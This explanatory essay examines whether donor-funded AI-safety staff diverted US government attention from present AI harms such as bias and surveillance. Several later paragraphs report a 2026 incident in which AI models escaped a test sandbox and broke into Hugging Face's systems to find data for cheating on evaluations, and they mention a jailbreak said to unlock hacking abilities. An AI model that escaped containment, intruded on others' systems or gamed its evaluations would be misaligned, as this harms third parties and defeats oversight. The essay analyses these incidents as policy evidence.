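# Did Catastrophic-Risk Staff Skew Government AI Agendas? The AI Ethics Critics' Charge and the Evidence

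## The dispute, the two camps and the staff at issue

Since 2023, researchers and advocates who work on bias, labor and surveillance have accused a group of wealthy donors of skewing government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The donors worry mainly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they have paid for experts to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The critics say those experts drew officials' attention to the risk of human extinction and the largest AI models, and away from people AI systems already hurt.

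Most people on both sides want governments to regulate AI. They disagree about which harms governments should address first and who should advise the officials who decide.

### The two camps

The ethics critics who make the charge come largely from research on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape their machines. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace these origins in *Views on AI aren't binary*, which compares the two camps. Advocates for civil rights, labor and privacy share much of the critics' outlook. The critics focus on present harms, meaning those from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, worker monitoring and wrongful denial of benefits. In January 2020, for instance, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed, after facial recognition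 software matched his old driver's license photo to a security image. Ethics critics tend to see a case like this more as a social problem than a technical one. In their view, the software reproduces an existing inequality, and the people who build and buy it should answer for the result.

Older writing often calls these "near-term" harms. Bristow and colleagues object to that label because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and to "long-term" because the dangers it describes could arrive within a decade.

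The other camp, the safety side, is made up of researchers, funders and staff whose main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning mass-casualty or society-wide damage from AI through misuse or loss of control. The standard example of misuse is a terrorist group using a model to help it build a biological weapon. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. The usual example is a system that escapes human control for good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, summarize the reasoning behind this concern. As AI systems become more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions toward a goal without supervision. Developers find it hard to specify the exact goal they want, so a system may learn a slightly different one. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable enough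 system would have reason to gather them, even against human interests. Some on the safety side think the danger is close, including Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and believes that little time remains to prevent such a system (KPBS, 2025).

Bristow and colleagues trace this camp's ideas to mid-twentieth-century work on controlling machines. Many of its current members arrived through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and through longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a leading moral priority. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn among the most influential donors to the AI safety movement. Both also invested early in the AI company Anthropic. Moskovitz's philanthropy, then called Open Philanthropy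 and now Coefficient Giving, paid for the staff at the center of the dispute.

Much of the safety side's policy work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the spring of 2023 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4. This definition is awkward to write into law because the models it covers change with each new release, so policymakers have turned to compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one such threshold, for reporting to the government, at 10^26 arithmetic operations.

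By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^25, operations, which is a little under the threshold. A program that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims as fraudulent typically falls many orders of magnitude below it, regardless of how many people the program wrongs. Where a compute threshold is a government's only AI rule, no AI rule covers such programs, which is why the threshold matters so much to the ethics critics.

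### Why they distrust each other

Bristow and colleagues found that both camps doubt technology companies take responsibility seriously, want strong regulation, and support many of the same proposals. Their root disagreement is arguably about how likely AI is to escape human control. The safety side generally thinks that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Ethics critics think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all.

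How much the diverted hearings matter depends heavily on that number. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the expected loss among the some 8 billion people alive is 80 million lives, and diverting a few Senate hearings from hiring software seems minor by comparison. If the chance is practically zero, those hearings achieved nothing. Many ethics critics would reject this calculation as well as the probability. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety side as leaning toward protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the ethics critics as giving priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

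The complaints have become personal. Bristow and colleagues record them as stereotypes that shape the public debate, without endorsing them. Ethics critics describe the safety side as a closed circle of highly educated, affluent white men who assign probabilities to disasters without evidence, and who are free to worry about extinction because little else about AI threatens them. Some trace this outlook to eugenics. The critics also accuse the safety side of having conflicts of interest and of being skilled at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. The safety side complains that its opponents dismiss the danger without an argument, resort to ridicule (one critic calls large language models "spicy autocorrect"), and treat honest warnings as a cover for other motives. To people who expect a catastrophe, working only on present harms can look futile.

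The dispute also concerns what counts as "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. In practice, they find, safety researchers often treat those topics as marginal or as part of another field. Where the field's boundary is drawn affects whom officials regard as experts and consult. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, add that a narrow definition could also hurt the safety side, because if the public comes to equate safety with preventing extinction, people who doubt that AI could cause extinction may resist ordinary safety measures too.

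"Ethics critics" and "safety side" are names for two positions in an argument, and plenty of people hold some of each or belong to neither camp. Much of the peer-reviewed research that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed deals with topics such as noisy data and attacks that fool a classifier, which fit neither stereotype. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counts a third group, motivated by business revenue and national security. Political party is also a poor guide to which camp someone belongs to. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the American right between technology libertarians and nationalist populists.

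### How an outside funder can pay for a government worker

In a placement, an outside funder pays for the salary or training of someone who works in a government office, legislature or advisory body. Placements are lawful in the United States and were common long before the dispute over AI.

Federal law generally forbids executive branch employees to take outside pay for their government work, but the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides a way around this restriction. It lets agencies temporarily borrow people from state and local governments, universities and other eligible organizations, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* page. Those organizations include nonprofits, as Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains, and the agency may cover all, part or none of the person's salary.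 When the agency pays nothing, the home organization can keep the person on its payroll, and a foundation can fund that organization. An assignment can last two years, with an extension of up to two more.

The main substantive condition for an assignment is loose. According to the Department of the Interior's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program*, the assignment must be of mutual concern and benefit to the agency and the outside organization. The practice is not unusual. OES, a federal office that tests whether government programs work, has used the Act to bring in behavioral scientists from dozens of nonprofits and universities.

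Congress is a separate case, though press accounts have obscured this. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that the 1970 Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. But the Act's list of federal agencies covers executive agencies, the courts and support bodies such as the Library of Congress, not the personal offices of senators and representatives. Those offices take outside-funded fellows under House and Senate ethics rules. A fellow who works full time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a congressional fellowship for scientists since 1973.

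Good-government groups object that the placements are improper even if they are lawful. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, argues that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he criticized the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the AI fellowship at the center of the dispute.

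The offices say yes largely because they have few technical people of their own. Congress closed its in-house advisory body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Private companies pay engineers far more than the government does, but pay is only part of the difficulty. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that government hiring managers and AI engineers come from different worlds and often fail to find each other. At a Washington think tank, he had found it safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI than to hire technical people with no policy experience.

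Zwetsloot runs a fellowship and has a stake in that diagnosis, but lawmakers with no such stake describe the same shortage. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat on a congressional committee who wanted a special panel on AI because it would be "a waste" to have the committee's own staff learn the subject in depth. Lawmakers who think this way will rarely turn down a trained person who costs them nothing. Zwetsloot concedes that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs permanent in-house expertise.

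### From 2022 to September 2026

In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and data privacy. The Blueprint was close to the ethics critics' agenda. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and the public argument changed quickly.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in the safety camp, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Ethics critics responded that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

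The extinction statement followed in May, from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers, executives and investors signed it, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). The statement proposed no policy and contained no objection to work on discrimination or surveillance. Still, some of its signers ran the companies whose products the ethics critics study, which caused lasting suspicion.

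In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro, summarizing the investigation for Fortune, reported critics' fear that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology firms. Within three weeks of Politico's report, Biden signed his executive order on AI and Britain opened an international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park.

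Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order contained both civil rights provisions and the compute threshold, so both camps lost when it was repealed. David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI, was openly hostile to the safety side and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Catastrophic risk returned to the center of debate in the second week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action, with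 ideas ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" to an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Solender also found that Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency and that the one AI-related bill the House speaker had scheduled dealt with data centers.

The present-harms objection returned within days, this time against AI company CEOs. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of extinction suits executives because it lets them avoid dealing with known harms, and pointed out that the warnings came just as opposition to data centers was growing. On September 29 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. Two days later Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, interviewed Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in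 facial analysis software. Gebru called what was happening regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, and said the companies were lobbying to police themselves to escape liability under existing law.

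## The displacement argument and what would confirm it

The critics' charge is a claim about cause and effect, and it has five links:

1. Wealthy funders choose catastrophic risk as their cause.
2. Staff whose salaries or training they pay for carry that cause into government offices.
3. Officials in those offices adopt its framing of what makes AI dangerous.
4. Those officials have only so much time for AI.
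5. Present harms therefore get less attention than they would otherwise have had.

The last link is agenda displacement, in which one issue loses government attention or resources because another gains them. Any link can be true even if the next one is false. A foundation can pay for staff who change nobody's mind, and a senator who becomes frightened of advanced AI can add a hearing on it without dropping one on another issue.

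### Who argues for which link

Most critics argue for only one or two steps of the displacement argument, and few defend all of them. Several of the best known had technology companies in mind and said little about government staff.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give an account of where the staff come from. They describe the safety side as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and study how it forms through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their opening example is an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, absorbs the community's ideas online and takes a job building language models, then realizes that the same community increasingly shapes how policymakers think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community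 gains lasting influence over the debate as its members spread through companies, universities and policy organizations. That would explain why people in very different institutions hold similar views even if nobody coordinated them, but it doesn't show what any of them did once they were there.

Gebru and Torres (2024) attack the cause itself in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the thinking behind the push for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the people pursuing AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalized groups. This argument is mainly about the people who build AI, and it applies to the funders only so far as they share the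 builders' outlook.

The claim that staff change how officials think comes mostly from press interviews. More than half a dozen skeptical AI and biosecurity researchers told Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that the network of funded staff was skewing how policymakers discuss AI safety. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave licensing as an example of what she expected to follow. Under this proposal, companies would need government permission to work on advanced AI, which looks sensible if officials think the danger lies in a few very powerful systems. Raji thought it would entrench the few companies able to comply and do nothing about bias, misinformation or privacy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules aimed at frontier models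 would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. His reply addresses her concern about entrenchment, but not her complaint that the rules would miss the harms she studies.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, supplied the argument's premise that time is limited. Capitol Hill has little patience for technology, he told Politico, and "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". A spokesperson for RAND, a think tank that received Open Philanthropy money, answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That answer applies to think-tank analysts, who can write two reports, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where a Senate leader may have floor time for only one bill.

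Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial analysis software, argues for the final link. In a book excerpt reposted as AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she writes that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She does not oppose work on deadly AI systems, and points governments to the long campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objects on moral grounds. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says the existential arguments imply waiting until the most privileged people are in danger before treating a risk as big enough to care about. Whittaker was responding to alarm about AI in general, and in Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s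 biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* she was criticizing Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had just left Google to warn about the technology.

Buolamwini's and Whittaker's complaints do not depend on outside-funded fellows having worked in congressional offices. Evidence that public alarm about extinction crowds out attention to present harms would support both complaints, but it would not show whether the staff skewed agendas. That evidence has to come from the offices where they worked.

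### Two ways present harms could lose

The charge also conflates two mechanisms. In the competition version, catastrophic risk and present harms are separate issues that compete for the same hearings, staff hours and money. In the redefinition version, officials discuss AI harm as much as before but mean something different by it. They treat risk as a property of a model that engineers can test for and fix, and they stop asking who was wronged and what that person is owed.

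A researcher can test the competition version by counting how much attention AI harms receive, but the redefinition version can be true even while every such count is rising.

### Competition for time

Political scientists and sociologists studied competition between issues long before the argument over AI. In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed that social problems compete for space in public arenas such as legislative committees, newspapers and foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can handle at once, because a committee has only so many hearing days and a newspaper only so many columns. They also argued that this competition happens at two levels. Different problems compete for attention, and different descriptions of the same problem compete for acceptance. The two versions of the charge against the safety side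 correspond to these two levels.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a theory close to Venkatasubramanian's "one shot". Kingdon argued that major policy change is possible only when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and a favorable political mood coincide. He called such moments policy windows and thought they close quickly. Advocates who already have a draft when one opens have a large advantage. If ChatGPT opened a window for AI law in 2023, it mattered which advocates had both a draft and access to policymakers.

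There is some evidence that attention can be zero-sum. In 1992, the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu tested the idea on three issues then prominent in the United States: the Gulf War, the recession and the federal deficit. Zhu found signs that one issue gained public concern partly by drawing it away from the others.

The theory has important limits here, though, because Congress does much of its work in parallel. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner stressed in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that committees and agencies handle many issues at the same time, while leaders can deal with only a few. One Senate committee can examine facial recognition in the same week that another examines bioweapons. The committees compete later, when both want floor time. Displacement is therefore more plausible for passing laws than for holding hearings, which is a problem for researchers because hearings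 are much easier to count.

The total attention government gives an issue can also grow. Baumgartner and Jones found in earlier work that as nuclear power became controversial, more congressional committees claimed a say over it and held more hearings. Alarm about AI could have the same effect, taking time from unrelated subjects such as broadband or highway policy. Civil rights advocates working on AI might then benefit.

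Kingdon also described spillovers, in which success in one field makes success in a neighboring field easier. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, for example, then trucking and railroads in 1980. Two harms from the same technology may be more like airlines and trucking than like the Gulf War and the federal deficit, which had little in common. A lawmaker who learns how language models work to address one harm does not have to learn it again for the other. The theory does not settle which comparison fits AI better.

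### Share and level: a toy example

Much of the public argument about displacement confuses an issue's share of all attention to AI with the total amount of attention the issue gets. Its share can fall even as that amount rises, if attention to AI as a whole grows faster.

Suppose that Congress holds 10 hearings on AI in one year, 8 of them on present harms, and two years later holds 40, 20 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, so a critic could fairly say that catastrophic risk has taken over a large part of the agenda. But the number of hearings on present harms has more than doubled, as a defender of the safety side could fairly point out.

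If the share of hearings on present harms falls from 80 to 50 percent, their number drops only if the total grows by less than a factor of 1.6 (80 divided by 50). If the total had grown from 10 to 16, there would still have been 8 hearings on present harms.

Neither figure shows whether displacement occurred. That depends on what Congress would have done without the push on catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly.

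| Toy scenario | AI hearings | Present-harms share | Present-harms hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| After, as it happened | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Counterfactual A: little interest in AI | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Counterfactual B: ChatGPT alone raises interest | 30 | 80% | 24 |

Under counterfactual A, present harms gained 12 hearings from the alarm about catastrophe. Under counterfactual B, they lost 4, even though the number of hearings on them rose from 8 to 20. The break-even point is 25 AI hearings in total, since 80 percent of 25 is 20. The dispute in this example therefore depends on whether Congress would have held more than 25 AI hearings without the alarm. ChatGPT reached a mass audience within months of its release, and lawmakers may well have taken a strong interest in AI without help from any group's fellows. A rise in hearings on present harms is therefore weaker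 evidence against displacement than the safety side tends to assume.

The right measure also depends on how scarce AI legislation is. If Congress holds many hearings and passes many AI laws, the level of attention to present harms matters most. If Venkatasubramanian is right and it passes only one, the share of that law devoted to present harms matters most, and twenty hearings may have no effect.

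### Risk as a property of the model

In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a lecturer at Columbia University, argue for the redefinition version. They object to treating risk as an objective property of an AI model. Companies and experts choose which risks to name and measure, sort them into taxonomies, set red lines and add safeguards, but their technical vocabulary makes the result look neutral. They argue that once everyone accepts that the danger lies in the model, responsibility for it passes to the laboratories and the specialists who test their systems. Rights, accountability and remedy (what an injured person can claim, and from whom) then get little attention.

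Domino and Weedon apply this to two events of 2026. In June Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government then issued an export control directive that led the company to suspend access. Officials cited a possible jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that could unlock hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon note that the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and that the discussion centered on what the models could do and where to set thresholds. Anthropic responded with a framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

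A few weeks later OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for data that would help them cheat on their evaluations. News reports described a "rogue" agent. Domino and Weedon write that an independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, although it described several human decisions about design and configuration that contributed to the breach. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. In Domino and Weedon's view, the early coverage focused on the spectacle of a runaway machine and overlooked the human decisions and the consequences for users, developers and platforms.

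The older case of the Dutch tax authority shows why the difference matters. According to an essay in TIME, the authority used risk profiles created with AI systems, wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. A regulator who thinks of risk as a property of models would ask whether anyone had tested the system before use and how often it was wrong. The answers would have been useful, but a falsely accused family also needs to learn that software flagged them, to appeal to a person who can overrule it, and to get their money back, and even a strict testing law may provide none of these.

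Others have made related arguments. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They also noted reports that companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products. In *The siren song of AI safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society argued that "AI safety" is better understood as a well-funded community than as a concept, and that this community increasingly sets the terms of debate.

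In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three founding texts, one each by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They argue that each story narrows the range of policies that seem reasonable. People who fear extinction favor centralized control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars treat the harms as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. The paper's criticism therefore isn't limited to the safety side. Comparing three manifestos can clarify the logic of each framing, but it is not evidence that any official adopted one.

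The redefinition version has a weakness as a charge against placed staff: in Domino and Weedon's two cases, those who treated risk as a property of the model were AI companies, reporters and Trump administration officials. Domino and Weedon stress the companies' part, listing the risk frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and describing such documents as a form of soft influence. Companies have their own reasons to prefer a definition of risk that their engineers can manage. Congressional fellows may have carried the same definition into government, but there is no evidence of this in these cases.

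Some people make the opposite complaint about how "safety" was redefined. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, called it absurd to use one term for both the survival of civilization and the diversity of people in generated pictures. He thought the confusion served people who are preoccupied with diversity and good at working bureaucracies. Solana is a critic of content moderation and does not speak for the safety side, but like Chen, he thinks an organized group captured the word "safety", though he blames a different group.

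### The Distraction Argument and its rebuttal

The most systematic reply to the charge comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They collected the complaint from editorials, blog posts and interviews, and rebuilt it as what they call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

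- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders focus their bills on possible future systems.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract follows from the two premises.

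One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The other six list academic posts. Uuk's employer has an interest in the answer, which is a reason to check the reasoning closely but not to dismiss it.

For each supposed effect, the paper considers whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Its reply on investment is the most convincing. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. The product attracted investment, and its success then made people worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

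The reply on executives is more mixed. Swoboda and colleagues observe that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the 2023 extinction statement, and that powerful industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down their risks. But a list of signatures is weak evidence of who gets meetings with senators. They also grant that executives who push for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, though they attribute this to ordinary commercial behavior.

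The evidence on how companies frame the debate is thin. The paper cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That was damage control after a public embarrassment, not evidence of what Google's lobbyists discussed in Washington. The other example is a complaint by whistleblowers that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. The complaint suggests that OpenAI was not eager to publicize danger of any kind, but a company can silence its staff on specific problems while its chief executive talks freely about distant ones.

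For evidence about politicians, the paper relies on California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and on Biden's executive order, which dealt with bias, fraud and job loss as well as frontier models. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialized systems. Ethics critics could also make that objection. But in September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier AI, which makes the veto weaker evidence than it seemed. A state governor's decisions are also a poor test of the charge, which is about fellows in Washington.

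The reconstruction also makes the argument easier to defeat than it should be. Swoboda and colleagues write the first premise so that talk of existential risk must have all four effects, which means refuting any one of them makes the premise false. Yet critics need to show only one effect to make their case. If political leaders did turn their bills toward future systems, present harms could get less attention even if investment and corporate messaging never changed.

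More seriously for this dispute, the argument's premises do not mention staff placed in government. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument in its popular form and say they are not trying to reproduce any one critic's view. That form concerns public discussion, but a fellow who drafts a bill in a Senate office could change the bill without affecting public discussion. The paper also does not address the redefinition version, which would still stand even if attention to present harms were shown to have grown.

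The rebuttal is most effective against the second premise. Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and that an alarming risk can draw people into thinking about other risks from the same technology. They cite data that Grunewald gathered in 2023 on policies, web searches and funding. They accept that there could be some distraction. For example, a person worried about present harms might put money into cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, while a person worried about a rogue system might think that money wasted. They conclude that the Distraction Argument is largely unsupported. That is fair to the popular argument, which its supporters usually assert without evidence. But an unsupported claim may still be true, and the growth in attention to present harms that the paper cites cannot settle the matter without an estimate of how much attention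 those harms would have received if people had been less concerned about catastrophic risk.

### The size of the risks and the word "speculative"

Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety side, came to think that the question of distraction was unimportant. If the two camps agreed on how large the risks are, the question would be settled, because the harm done by diverting a hearing depends on the size of those risks. He would rather the camps argued directly about the risks' probability and scale.

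Bristow and colleagues lend this some support. They list whether resources are zero-sum among the disputes that grow out of the deeper disagreement about rogue AI. People's views on whether distraction happens may therefore depend on how dangerous they think rogue AI is, when ideally they would depend on evidence about government.

Grunewald's reply works better for the moral question than for the factual one. Whether displacement happened does not depend on the chance of extinction. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent could still regret losing a cheap, useful rule on benefit fraud software, particularly if dropping it made no one safer from rogue AI. Objections to outside-funded staff writing laws in which their funder has an interest do not depend on the risk estimate either. The camps show little sign of agreeing on probabilities, so waiting until they do would leave the question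 of what happened in government unanswered for a long time.

Critics have most often called catastrophic risk "speculative". In 2023, Venkatasubramanian called the focus on it "speculative science fiction" and asked what the claims rested on, how likely they were and how certain anyone could be. Those are good questions, and they combine two separate complaints, that nobody has seen the mechanism at work and that nobody can defensibly quantify the risk.

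The Hugging Face breach largely answers the complaint about mechanism. AI systems left the environment their developers had confined them to and broke into another company's computers to pursue a goal nobody wanted them to have. The safety side had been describing roughly this behavior for years. After July 2026, critics can no longer call the escape of AI systems from human control pure fiction.

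The breach does much less to answer the complaint about numbers. Nobody reported deaths, and people dealt with the intrusion. Human extinction would require far more capable systems that people could not stop and whose goals led them to kill. Even ten such incidents would not give a reliable frequency for an event that can happen only once. It is still reasonable to call any particular probability of extinction speculative, including a very low one.

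Domino and Weedon would add that people configured the test, and that calling the agent "rogue" excuses them. The two readings are compatible, because human carelessness in setting up powerful systems is part of what the safety side fears. A company that suffered a break-in also faces the questions about liability and disclosure that ethics critics want the law to answer. The breach was both an early sign of catastrophic risk and a harm that had already happened, so it doesn't fit well in a debate that treats every concern as one or the other.

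Some critics had already moved away from outright dismissal. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, says in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that it takes short-, mid- and long-term risks from powerful AI seriously. It objects to a debate driven by extreme predictions, both optimistic and pessimistic, because it believes such a debate weakens AI governance. A critic with this view can accept everything that happened in 2026 and still maintain that officials are focusing on the wrong issues.

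### What three hypotheses predict

There are at least three explanations for how attention to present harms might change once catastrophic risk reaches the agenda, and their predictions differ.

| Hypothesis | Work on present harms as attention to catastrophic risk rises | Offices after placed staff arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls below its counterfactual level | Do less on present harms than similar offices without such staff |
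| Mutual reinforcement | Rises above its counterfactual level | Do as much or more on present harms |
| Third cause | Follows lobbying, elections or news | Change no more than similar offices without such staff |

If displacement is right, an office that had been working on hiring software or facial recognition should slow that work after a fellow arrives and pick it up again after the fellow leaves. The best evidence would be successive drafts of one bill in which protections for workers or benefit claimants disappear while sections on frontier AI grow, together with testimony from staff about who asked for the change. For the redefinition version, the evidence would be a change in the kind of protection, from rights to notice, appeal and compensation to duties to test models.

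Comparing offices that have fellows with offices that don't would be misleading by itself. Horizon's director told Politico that it does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices, so the offices have a large say in who comes. A senator who wants an AI fellow is probably already planning AI work, and may already worry about catastrophic risks. Tracking an office before and after a fellow arrives, and comparing it with a similar office that has no fellow, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a senator might ask for a fellow just as the office changes direction.

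Attention to present harms and attention to future dangers may instead reinforce each other. The TIME essay argues that the two share root causes, including developers' inability to reliably make AI systems behave as intended. It mentions a health system that was designed to allocate care according to need but discriminated instead. If the same fault produces an unfair triage tool today and an uncontrollable agent later, rules on testing could help with both. Writing in Noema in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Blake Richards and two colleagues made a similar point from the critics' side. They warned that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, but also held that work on present concerns would help counter the longer-term risks. If this hypothesis is right, bills should cover both kinds of harm and win votes from both camps' allies. Survey experiments can test a narrower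 part of it, whether reading about catastrophe makes people less worried about bias or job loss, but they can't show how a committee spends its time.

A popular new product can raise interest in extinction and discrimination at the same time, so a rise in both would not be enough to show that attention to one increases attention to the other.

The third hypothesis is that something else moved the agenda, most obviously industry lobbying. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with participants including Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once said he was "freaked out" by frontier AI, now wanted to know exactly what threat or harm a law would stop. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy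 at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that by 2025 the industry had super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, with $100 million behind them. If lobbying is the main cause, bills on discrimination and bills on frontier AI should tend to stall in the same sessions, whether or not the offices involved had fellows. A change of government should also set back both camps, as Trump's revocation of Biden's order did.

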